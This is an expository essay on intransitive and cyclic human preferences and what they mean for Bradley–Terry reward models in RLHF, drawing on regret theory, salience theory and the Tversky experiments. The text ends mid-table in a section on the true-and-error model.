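# Regret, Cyclic Choice and the Transitivity Assumption in Pairwise Reward Models

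## How comparisons become scores, and what transitivity demands

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model that gives each response to a prompt a score, and they then adjust the language model to produce responses that score well. To turn choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. This assumption implies transitivity, meaning that if annotators mostly prefer A to B and mostly prefer B to C, they must mostly prefer A to C. Psychologists and economists have disputed whether people's choices obey that rule at least since Amos Tversky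 published "Intransitivity of Preferences" in 1969.

### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip they preferred. The scores they fitted to the answers work like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to a general-purpose assistant, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave 6 comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. InstructGPT is long out of date, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement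 Learning* (2026) still describes the Bradley–Terry objective it used as the most common one for reward models.

Write s(A) for the score of response A to a given prompt. The model is

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula is older than its name. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average, over all recorded choices, of

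loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap of 1 means the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31; if the annotator picks B, it is 1.31. A choice of A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, which is the probability the model gave B, and a choice of B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. When 73 annotators in 100 choose A, the two effects cancel and the gap stays the same. Predictions depend only on gaps, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by convention.

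In the next stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the ideal outcome, each response has a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). A score gap of d therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(d/β), so the size of the gap matters as well as its direction. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and so still assumes transitivity.

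### Why the log-odds cancel

The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of A over B are simply s(A) − s(B), and so they add along a chain:

log-odds(A over C) = s(A) − s(C) = [s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that annotators will prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time. The third figure follows from the other two, without anyone comparing A with C. Swapping two responses only changes the sign of the log-odds, so the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A add up to zero.

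A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, cannot meet the requirement that the log-odds around the loop sum to zero. If each response wins more than half of its comparisons with the next, all three log-odds are positive, and so is their sum. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as the simplest example of a pattern that no single reward can express. Scoring a response separately for, say, accuracy and tone does not help if a weighted sum then combines the scores into one number, a point that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes about several existing systems.

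Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, work with any numerical strength of preference that changes sign when two items swap places, as log-odds do. Conversely, if these strengths sum to zero around every set of three items, there is a set of scores whose differences reproduce all of them. Checking every triple therefore fully tests the model's structure, at least for comparisons two at a time.

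### Three ways for data to break the model

Cycles are the most serious problem for scores. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The log-odds are 0.69 for each pair and sum to 2.08 around the cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal scores, so it predicts an even split for every pair despite the clear majorities. Replacing the logistic function with another curve would not help, because matching all three majorities would require s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which no scalar score can satisfy.

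Choices can also be transitive without fitting the logistic formula. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Each step has log-odds of 0.85, so the formula predicts that they prefer A to C about 84% of the time. If the real figure is 80%, the logistic form is wrong, but scores can still represent the choices. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three percentages under a flatter curve that reaches 70% at a gap of one and 80% at a gap of two. Researchers have used other curves too. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, though Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit much alike. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however wide the gap.

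If annotators prefer A to C only 60% of the time, the ranking A, B, C still agrees with every majority, but no increasing curve fits. The score difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so it must give a probability at least as high as either. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, order three transitivity conditions by strength. When A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons, moderate stochastic transitivity at least as often as in the less lopsided, and weak stochastic transitivity at least half the time. Any model that passes score differences through one common increasing curve implies the strong condition. The figures 70, 70 and 60 meet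 only the weak condition, the minimum that guarantees a ranking, so scores can still order the responses but can no longer supply the probabilities.

That loss affects training. With β set to 1, a score gap built up from the two 70% steps multiplies the odds of A against C by 5.4, whereas the direct comparison of A and C supports a factor of 1.5. With real data, fitting has to compromise between such figures. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as Borda scores, which are each response's average win rate against the others.

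Comparisons between AI systems sometimes fail to add up. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 non-tied votes, but their records against shared opponents imply 60.3%. Across families of related models, votes between near-copies were more one-sided than their scores predict. This distorted the predicted odds, but correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard. It is less clear that reward models have the same problem, since the Arena scores a whole model across many prompts and a reward model scores one response to one prompt. In a set of human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that the log-odds between two outputs of the same model were 1.17 times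 what Bradley–Terry scores predict, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone.

The remaining failure, menu dependence, occurs when a preference between two options changes with the other options offered. The Bradley–Terry formula is the two-option case of R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, which sets an option's share of the choices from any menu at e^s divided by the sum of e^s over everything on the menu. The ratio of A's share to B's is therefore the same whatever else is available. Suppose people choose A over B by 60% to 40%, but when C is added, 30% choose A, 40% choose B and 30% choose C. No fixed set of scores ranks A and B correctly in both menus, and a reward model scores each response without seeing the others, so adding C cannot change its scores for A and B. If adding C lowered the ratio of A's share to B's but left A ahead, the choices would still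 violate Luce's rule, but the order of the scores would remain correct.

Votes on two answers at a time cannot reveal menu dependence, because the menu never varies. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which four language models judged menus of two or three answers. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the original, raising the log-odds of an unrelated answer over the original by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). When they compared choices within the same prompt, the shift fell to 0.03 and its interval included zero, so part of the effect probably comes from pooling different prompts. InstructGPT's annotators saw up to nine responses at once, so the other responses could have influenced their judgment of any two.

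### Whose cycle it is

A cycle can occur in one person's individual answers, in one person's choice frequencies, or in a majority vote, and it is evidence of something different in each case.

An annotator who compares each pair once may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One such cycle is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats every answer as a random draw. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, three independent answers form a cycle about 13% of the time, and with equal scores 25% of the time. Because log-odds are additive in the model, the two directions around the cycle are equally likely, so a strong excess in one direction would be stronger evidence against the model than the presence of cycles alone. An annotator who ranks all the responses to a prompt, as InstructGPT's did, cannot produce a cycle among them, because a ranking is transitive by construction.

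When one person faces the same choices many times, the frequencies can run in a circle even though every single choice follows a transitive ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student whose advisor picks the alumni center over the library on 20 occasions out of 30, the library over the coffee shop on 20 out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center on 20 out of 30. The advisor always chooses whichever place is nearer to that day's classroom, and the classroom changes between Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so each day has its own transitive ranking by distance. Frequencies can also look transitive when no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. Suppose a second advisor makes each of the first two choices 90% of the time and picks the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. The first two preferences must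 hold together on at least 80% of occasions, and on each of those a transitive ranking would put the alumni center above the coffee shop.

The same arithmetic applies if three annotators, instead of three weekdays, rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Each annotator is transitive, but their majority votes form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses this case for preferences combined across evaluators. It matters for reward models because one model usually has to fit the pooled choices of many annotators, who often disagree. Any two of InstructGPT's training annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons. That much disagreement leaves room for majority cycles but doesn't show that they occur. Failing to detect cycles doesn't rule them out either. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) points out that the standard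 tests take transitivity as their null hypothesis, so they may fail to reject it only because they had too little data.

Whether to give up a single score depends on where cyclic and menu-dependent comparisons come from, and on whether they are common and stable enough in judgments of AI responses to justify the change. More data may help if they are mostly noise, but no amount of data will make a scalar score fit if they are settled features of how people compare things. There are four main views of their origin. Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, holds that people value an option partly by comparing its outcome, state by state, with what the rejected option would have given, and it predicts cycles in one particular direction. A second view is that each person's preferences are transitive and that cycles in the data come from mistakes or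 from preferences that vary between occasions, which suitable tests can distinguish from genuine intransitivity. A third view is that cycles arise when a majority vote merges several people's rankings or when one person weighs several criteria against each other. The fourth is that people judge two options partly in light of the others on offer, so their judgment of the same pair can change when the other options do.

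## The view that anticipated regret makes choices cyclic

Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, values each option on its own, by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In regret theory, an option's value depends on what it is compared with, because the regret a person expects from choosing it depends on the option turned down. Loomes and Sugden, Peter Fishburn, and David Bell all published versions of the theory in 1982. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that expected utility appears to fail because money does not fully describe an outcome. Someone who learns that another choice would have paid more may feel a loss that the payoff leaves out, and a person who expects that feeling may give up some money to avoid it.

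### From regret to a rule of choice

Loomes and Sugden describe an option by the outcome it gives in each state, a state being one way an uncertain matter could turn out. Each outcome has a utility u, which is what it would be worth to someone who received it without having chosen it. Suppose a person picks A, rejects B, and state s occurs. In the compact notation of Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, the person ends up with

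u(A_s) + R(u(A_s) − u(B_s)).

R is zero when the two options do equally well. It is negative when B would have done better, which is regret, and positive when A did better, which the theory calls rejoicing. Had the person picked B instead, the result would have been u(B_s) + R(u(B_s) − u(A_s)). Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the net advantage of A in that state. Writing d for u(A_s) − u(B_s), the advantage is

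Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

The person chooses A over B when the sum of these advantages, weighted by the probability p_s of each state, is positive:

Σ p_s Q(u(A_s) − u(B_s)) > 0.

Q is odd (Q(−d) = −Q(d)) because swapping A and B reverses the subtraction. Each state's contribution to the case for B over A is the negative of its contribution to the case for A over B, so the rule can never favour each option over the other.

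People can feel regret and still maximize expected utility. Suppose regret hurts twice as much as rejoicing pleases, but both grow in proportion to the gap, so that R(d) is d for gains and 2d for losses. Then Q(d) = 4d, and the weighted sum is four times the difference between the two expected utilities. Each option again has its own score, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

What Loomes and Sugden need is regret aversion, the assumption that large regrets hurt out of proportion to their size. It makes Q convex for gains, so that the curve steepens as the gap widens, and because Q is odd it bends the opposite way for losses. Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, single this out as the property that matters most for behaviour. They state it for a more general version of the theory, which Loomes and Sugden published in 1987 and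 which replaces Q(u(x) − u(y)) with any function Ψ(x, y) that changes only its sign when x and y swap places. For outcomes x > y > z, regret aversion then means that

Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z).

One large gap counts for more than the two smaller gaps that make it up.

### Three options and three states

Three options are enough to turn that inequality into a cycle. Let the three states be equally likely and let utility equal payoff.

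| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each option pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so any theory based only on an option's own payoffs and their probabilities must give all three options the same value. The options differ only in which state each payoff occurs in. In every comparison, one option pays 1 more than the other in two states and 2 less in the third. The values below are averages over the three states for three shapes of Q. The signed square root is √d for gains and −√|d| for losses.

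| Comparison | Gaps by state | Q(d) = d | Q(d) = d³ | Signed square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1, −1, 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.20 |
| B over C | −1, 2, −1 | 0 | 2 | −0.20 |
| C over A | 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | −0.20 |

With the cubic, A over B comes to (−1 − 1 + 8)/3 = 2, and the other two comparisons contain the same numbers in another order. The person therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In each pair, the person prefers the option that is much better in one state to the option that is slightly better in two, because rejecting the former risks the largest regret. A linear function gives three ties. With the square root, which flattens as gaps grow, two small advantages outweigh one large advantage, and the cycle reverses, so the person prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

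The cubic is only a convenient choice. The gaps in each comparison add up to zero, so adding any multiple of d to Q leaves the table unchanged. Nor does the direction depend on utility being equal to payoff. If the step in utility from 1 to 2 is a and the step from 2 to 3 is b, each of the three comparisons has the value

[Q(a + b) − Q(a) − Q(b)] / 3,

which is positive for every a and b if Q is convex for gains. A person might care a great deal about getting 3 rather than 2, or hardly at all, and regret aversion would still predict the same cycle.

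This makes the theory falsifiable. Random answers under the Bradley–Terry model favour neither direction of cycle, and a theory that merely allowed intransitive preferences could fit either one after the fact. Regret theory rules out one of them. If people reliably prefer B to A, C to B and A to C in this table, no choice of utilities can make their preferences consistent with regret aversion, though the formula without that assumption would still fit with a flattening Q. Experimenters have tested the prediction with choices between money lotteries.

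### Why assume that large regrets weigh more

Loomes and Sugden assumed a convex Q in order to explain choices that conflict with expected utility, not to produce cycles. The best-known example is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Expected utility rules out this combination, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from each.

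Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0, one million a utility of 1 and five million a utility of 1.4, that Q is the cubic, and that the lotteries are statistically independent. In the first choice, the certain million is better by 1 with a probability of 1%, which contributes 0.01 in its favor, and worse by 0.4 with a probability of 10%, which contributes 0.0064 against it, so the person takes the certain million. In the second choice, there is an 8.9% chance that the riskier lottery pays five million while the safer one pays nothing. Cubing that gap of 1.4 and multiplying by the probability gives 0.244 in favor of the riskier lottery. This outweighs the 0.099 from the cases in which the safer lottery pays a million and the riskier one pays nothing, so the person takes the riskier lottery. With the same utilities and a linear Q, the person would gamble both times.

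Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, show that regret can explain the Allais paradox only if Q(a + b) exceeds Q(a) + Q(b) for some gains, the same inequality that produces the cycle in the table. This condition is slightly weaker than convexity, and they give a function that satisfies it but is not convex everywhere. Economists who use regret theory to explain the paradox must therefore also accept the cycles. Herweg and Müller note that most theories that explain the paradox keep transitivity, which rules out cycles, and give up the independence axiom, the rule that mixing the same third lottery into two options should not change the preference between them.

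Regret theory also makes a prediction about Allais's choices that those alternatives do not. Suppose the probabilities and prizes in the second pair stay the same, but a single draw settles both lotteries, so that the five million comes up in ten of the eleven cases in a hundred where the safer lottery pays one million. The safer lottery then wins by 1 with a probability of 1% and loses by 0.4 with a probability of 10%, as in the first pair, so the person should choose the safer option both times.

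### Fishburn's version and independent lotteries

Fishburn reached intransitive choice by a different route. His skew-symmetric bilinear utility applies to lotteries as lists of prizes with probabilities and ignores states. It starts from a function φ(x, y) that gives the strength of preference for prize x over prize y, with φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). If lottery p gives prize x_i with probability p_i, and lottery q gives prize y_j with probability q_j, the preference for p over q is

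φ(p, q) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j φ(x_i, y_j).

The sum runs over every pairing of a prize from one lottery with a prize from the other. "Skew-symmetric" refers to the change of sign. "Bilinear" means that the strength of preference for a mixture of two lotteries over any other lottery is the average of the strengths for the two, weighted as in the mixture. Setting φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) reduces the form to expected utility. According to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), Germain Kreweras had proposed this form in 1961. The same bilinear structure underlies maximal lotteries, a method of choosing at random when options form a cycle.

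When two lotteries are independent, p_i q_j is the probability of the state in which one pays x_i and the other pays y_j, so the formula is the regret rule with φ in place of Ψ. The two theories differ when lotteries share states. In the three-state table, A, B and C are the same lottery under Fishburn's formula, and a lottery compared with itself must score zero, so the cycle disappears.

Independent lotteries can also form cycles, provided their prizes or probabilities differ. An example under the same cubic is a safe bet with an 80% chance of paying 3, a long shot with a 40% chance of paying 5, and a sure payment of 2.

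| Comparison | Value |
|---|---|
| Safe bet over long shot | 0.4 |
| Long shot over sure payment | 6.0 |
| Sure payment over safe bet | 0.8 |

This cycle is also relevant to preference reversal, which David Grether and Charles Plott documented in 1979. Many people choose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. Here the person chooses the safer bet, but finds it as good as a sure 1.84 and the riskier bet as good as a sure 2.33. People price a bet by comparing it with money, and under regret theory that comparison need not agree with a direct choice between the bets.

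Regret theory and Fishburn's utility both belong to a wider class of models, in which a skew-symmetric function v(x, y) gives the strength of preference for x over y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues build on a 1974 result of Wayne Shafer, which uses such a function to represent intransitive preferences. To allow for noise, they suppose that a person chooses x when v(x, y) plus a random error is positive. If the error follows the standard logistic distribution, the log-odds of choosing x equal v(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model is the special case v(x, y) = s(x) − s(y), so a skew-symmetric function can replace the difference in scores without changing the rest of the formula.

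### Can regret be transitive?

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) argue in *Transitive regret* that no shape of Q can capture regret without producing cycles, because regret-based preferences that depart from expected utility must be intransitive. The three-state table nearly proves this for Loomes and Sugden's rule. All three comparisons have the value [Q(a + b) − Q(a) − Q(b)] / 3, so any nonzero value produces a cycle in one direction or the other. To avoid cycles for every choice of outcomes, Q(a + b) must equal Q(a) + Q(b) for all gains a and b. An increasing function with that property is linear, and with a linear Q the rule reduces to expected utility.

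Bikhchandani and Segal's theorem covers much more than weighted sums. It allows any continuous way of judging the whole list of possible regrets and their probabilities, such as giving extra weight to the worst regret. Even then, a preference that is complete, transitive, monotonic and continuous is based on regret only if it is expected utility. "Complete" means that the person ranks every pair of options or is indifferent between them, and "monotonic" means that more money is better.

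One step towards the theorem is a proposition that a transitive, continuous, regret-based preference must be indifferent between options with the same payoffs and probabilities, such as A, B and C in the table. The proposition does not assume completeness, and Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, show that it fails as stated. Their first counterexample gives every comparison the value −1, so no option is at least as good as another, or even as itself. The preference is trivially transitive, because transitivity applies only when one option is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, which never happens here. Their second counterexample gives each comparison a value of minus the average size of the gap between the two options, which is zero only when the options are identical.

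Both examples describe someone who can rank almost nothing, and requiring completeness excludes them. The theorem includes that requirement, so the examples show that a supporting step is missing an assumption, but they don't refute the main claim. They also don't affect the short argument from the table, because a weighted sum is always positive, negative or zero and therefore ranks every pair.

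A more substantial limit concerns which options a person compares. The argument from the table needs options whose outcomes line up across shared states, and Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, treat independent lotteries as a separate problem. For these, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan find exactly one family of curved functions that keeps the weighted-sum rule transitive:

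Q(d) = b(a^d − a^(−d)), with a > 1 and b > 0.

Multiplying out the sum shows that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher ratio of the expected value of a^u to the expected value of a^(−u). That ratio depends only on the lottery itself, so it acts as a score, and choices based on a score cannot be cyclic. The choices still differ from those of expected utility and can reproduce Allais's pattern. But this Q is convex for gains, so the same person would choose cyclically from the three-state table. With b = 1 and a = e, each comparison there has a value of 0.85. So whether a regretful person's choices look transitive can depend on whether the options share states.

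### Attention instead of regret

Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed salience theory in 2012, thirty years after regret theory, and it predicts many of the same choices without any appeal to regret. Its premise is that people pay most attention to states in which the two options' payoffs stand out from each other, and so overweight the probability of those states. In regret theory people take the probabilities at face value and dislike what might happen; in salience theory their sense of the probabilities is distorted. Writing v for the value of a payoff and w(x, y) for the extra weight on a state in which the options pay x and y, a person prefers the first option when

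Σ p_s w(x_s, y_s) [v(x_s) − v(y_s)] > 0.

The cubic has this form because d³ is d² times d. Each state's payoff gap gets an extra weight equal to the square of that gap. When the person compares A with B, state 3 has a gap of 2, so it has four times the weight of each of the other states. It gets two-thirds of the person's attention, although its probability is one-third. With these weights, A is worth 2.5 and B is worth 1.5. When the person compares B with C, attention moves to state 2, so B is worth 2.5 and C is worth 1.5.

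Herweg and Müller prove that this match is general. Every preference that fits the 1982 form of regret theory, with a Q that is convex for gains, also fits salience theory. Every preference that fits salience theory, provided that wider payoff gaps are more salient, also fits the generalised regret theory of 1987 and satisfies its version of regret aversion. Under the usual assumptions, neither converse holds. In salience theory, a gap between 1 and 3 stands out more than a gap between 101 and 103, a level effect that generalised regret theory permits but does not require. The 1982 form can produce this effect if each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, but it cannot reproduce the leading example of a salience function. In that example, only the size of the gap matters when one payoff is a gain and the other a loss. This would require utility to be linear, but the level effect among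 gains would require it to curve.

A cycle in the direction that regret theory predicts is therefore weak evidence that people anticipate regret. It supports the idea, common to both theories, that people compare options state by state and give disproportionate weight to large gaps. To tell the two theories apart, an experimenter could vary whether people will find out what the rejected option would have paid. This should affect their choices if they are trying to avoid regret, but there is no obvious reason it would if large gaps merely attract their attention.

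### Are cyclic choices irrational?

A developer who smooths cyclic choices into a ranking loses little if the choices are mistakes, but leaves out part of what people want if the choices are reasonable. Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that they are reasonable. In their view, an experience of regret is neither rational nor irrational, and someone who expects to have it can sensibly take it into account. They held that receiving B after turning down A is a different experience from receiving B after turning down C, so they rejected the transitivity axiom's assumption that the B which loses to A is the same thing as the B which beats C.

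This defence may excuse too much, since almost any set of choices looks consistent if the description of each outcome includes what the person rejected. Regret theory avoids being empty only because it restricts what these descriptions can contain. Only payoff differences within each state matter, the same function Q must apply to every choice, and the theory still rules out the reverse cycle.

The traditional objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. Someone who holds B and chooses by the cubic rule in the three-state table would pay up to about 0.33 to exchange it for A. A trader charges 0.2 for each of three exchanges: B for A, A for C, and C for B. The person accepts each offer because they prefer the new option to the one they hold. They end up with B again and 0.6 less in every state, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

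In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden answered that a person with cyclic pairwise preferences need not trade in an endless cycle and cannot be pumped into bankruptcy. Their argument relies on extending the theory to choices among more than two actions. The table makes this plausible. Someone who sees that A, B and C are all available is choosing among all three, and because the three are symmetrical, none is worth a fee to switch to. Someone who considers the three trades as a single plan will see that it ends in B minus 0.6. The regret rule never prefers an option that pays less than its rival in every state, so this person keeps B.

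Looking ahead also helps a person who decides on each trade as it comes, at least if the trader leaves after a refusal. Once holding C, the person would accept the last exchange, so taking C in the second exchange means returning to B and paying two more fees. The person prefers keeping A to that, and refuses. The first exchange is still attractive, so the person ends up with A, which they prefer to B, after paying a single fee of 0.2.

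Philosophers have described a version of the pump that works even on people with this kind of foresight. The trader makes three offers regardless of how the person responds, each time offering the option that the person prefers to the one in hand. The person will therefore accept the last offer in any case. If the person holds A at the second offer, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C. The person accepts, because B is better than C even with the extra fee. The same reasoning applies at the first offer. The person pays all three fees and returns to B, although refusing every offer would have been better in every state.

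To escape the money pump, the person must either choose a plan at the start and keep to it, or continue to count the options given up earlier as possible sources of regret, so that the second offer is no longer just a choice between A and C. Both responses go beyond the pairwise rule, and someone who applies that rule to each offer separately can still be exploited.

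## The view that people are transitive and err

Regret theory explains cycles as the result of a stable way of choosing. Other psychologists and economists doubt that there is much to explain. They think each person has transitive preferences but sometimes misreads a question, forgets a figure or presses the wrong button, and may also want different things on different days. Either errors or changing preferences can produce cycles in the data even if nobody ever holds a cyclic preference. Much of the argument goes back to an experiment designed to produce cycles.

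### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, asked Harvard students to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed each prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. He expected the same students to choose e over a, because the difference in probability between those two is harder to ignore.

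Eighteen students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Over five weeks, each made all ten comparisons 20 times, mixed with other gambles so that they would not remember earlier answers. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and by Tversky's test the violation was significant for five. In an interview afterwards, one student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind, and did not think it would lead to intransitive choices.

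In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that this significance test was wrong. Tversky had compared his statistic with a standard chi-square distribution, which is not valid here because weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities. When the data break them, the best-fitting transitive probabilities lie on the edge of the permitted region, at exactly one-half for the pairs that violate transitivity. With the correct distribution, only one student's violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, mention a later Bayesian analysis of the same data that still found some of the students to be intransitive.

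### A test that allows preferences to shift

Weak stochastic transitivity is a sensible test for someone who has one fixed ranking and errs less than half the time on every pair, because most of their answers on each pair will follow the ranking. It can fail when the ranking shifts, as with the advisor who always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's classroom. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that the rankings of Tversky's students may also have shifted, since Tversky wrote that people's evaluations fluctuate from moment to moment.

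They propose to test the triangle inequality instead, which any mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy. Consider the statements "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X". On any one occasion, a strict ranking makes either one or two of them true, because all three together would be a cycle and none of them would be the reverse cycle. Averaging over occasions gives

1 ≤ P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) + P(Z over X) ≤ 2.

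With up to five options, if every triple passes, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the choice frequencies. The advisor's three figures of two-thirds add up to exactly 2, the most allowed. Tversky's student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, which adds up to 2.15, and five of the other nine triples also exceed 2. But these excesses are small given only 20 choices per pair, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance alone could produce a misfit this large about a third of the time. Six of the eight students made choices outside the permitted range, but the misfit was statistically significant for only one of them.

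Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They updated the prizes for inflation and added two more sets of gambles, one with equal expected values and one with prizes such as movie rentals. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the triangle inequality significantly, both from the same student. They also tested 107 sets of pooled choices from earlier studies, including experiments on regret theory, and found four significant violations. At a 5% significance level, chance alone could produce both totals.

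Passing this test is weaker evidence of transitivity than it seems. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes a person who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X a third of the time, has the reverse cycle another third of the time, and ranks the options XYZ otherwise. This person chooses X over Y and Y over Z two-thirds of the time and Z over X one-third of the time, which satisfies both tests even though the preferences are cyclic on two occasions out of three. Even cycles that always run in the same direction can go undetected. A random ranking contributes an average of 1.5 to the sum, so if a person chooses by random rankings the rest of the time, a cycle can govern up to a third of the occasions before the sum exceeds 2.

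### Unequal errors

Someone with transitive preferences can also violate the triangle inequality. The second advisor's figures of 90%, 90% and 30% add up to 2.1, which is over the limit. Birnbaum obtains the same figures from a person with an unchanging ranking, XYZ, who errs 10% of the time on each of the first two pairs and 30% of the time on the third. The inequality can be used to test transitivity when preferences shift, but only if people never err, while weak stochastic transitivity allows for errors but not for shifts.

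Unequal errors can also make cycles run mostly in one direction. When Birnbaum's imaginary person answers each question once, the cycle X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X appears 24% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse cycle less than 1% of the time. The imbalance is therefore not proof of intransitive preferences. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti raised this objection in 1993 to studies that compared the number of cycles in each direction. They fitted a model in which nobody has cyclic preferences and error rates differ between choices, and found no support for intransitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues share that conclusion but are not satisfied with the defence, because the model needed error rates above 25% and they think a theory that lets errors approach 50% explains too little.

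Such an imbalance does not necessarily count against transitive preferences, but it still counts against the Bradley–Terry model, in which mistakes are rarest for the pair furthest apart in the ranking. An example from Birnbaum gives another reason to doubt that errors depend only on the distance between two scores. Someone who cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome picks each half the time. This person always prefers Rome plus a dollar to Rome alone, but picks Rome plus a dollar over Paris only half the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, if someone almost always chooses Rome plus a dollar over Rome, the two scores must be far apart. Since Rome and Paris have equal scores, Rome plus a dollar should also beat Paris nearly every time.

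### Asking the same question twice

Researchers can estimate errors without assuming transitivity by repeating each question within a short session. If a person's real preference stays the same during the session, any change of answer must be an error. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, illustrates this true-and-error model with 100 people who choose between A and B twice.

| | A second time | B second time |
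|---|---|---|
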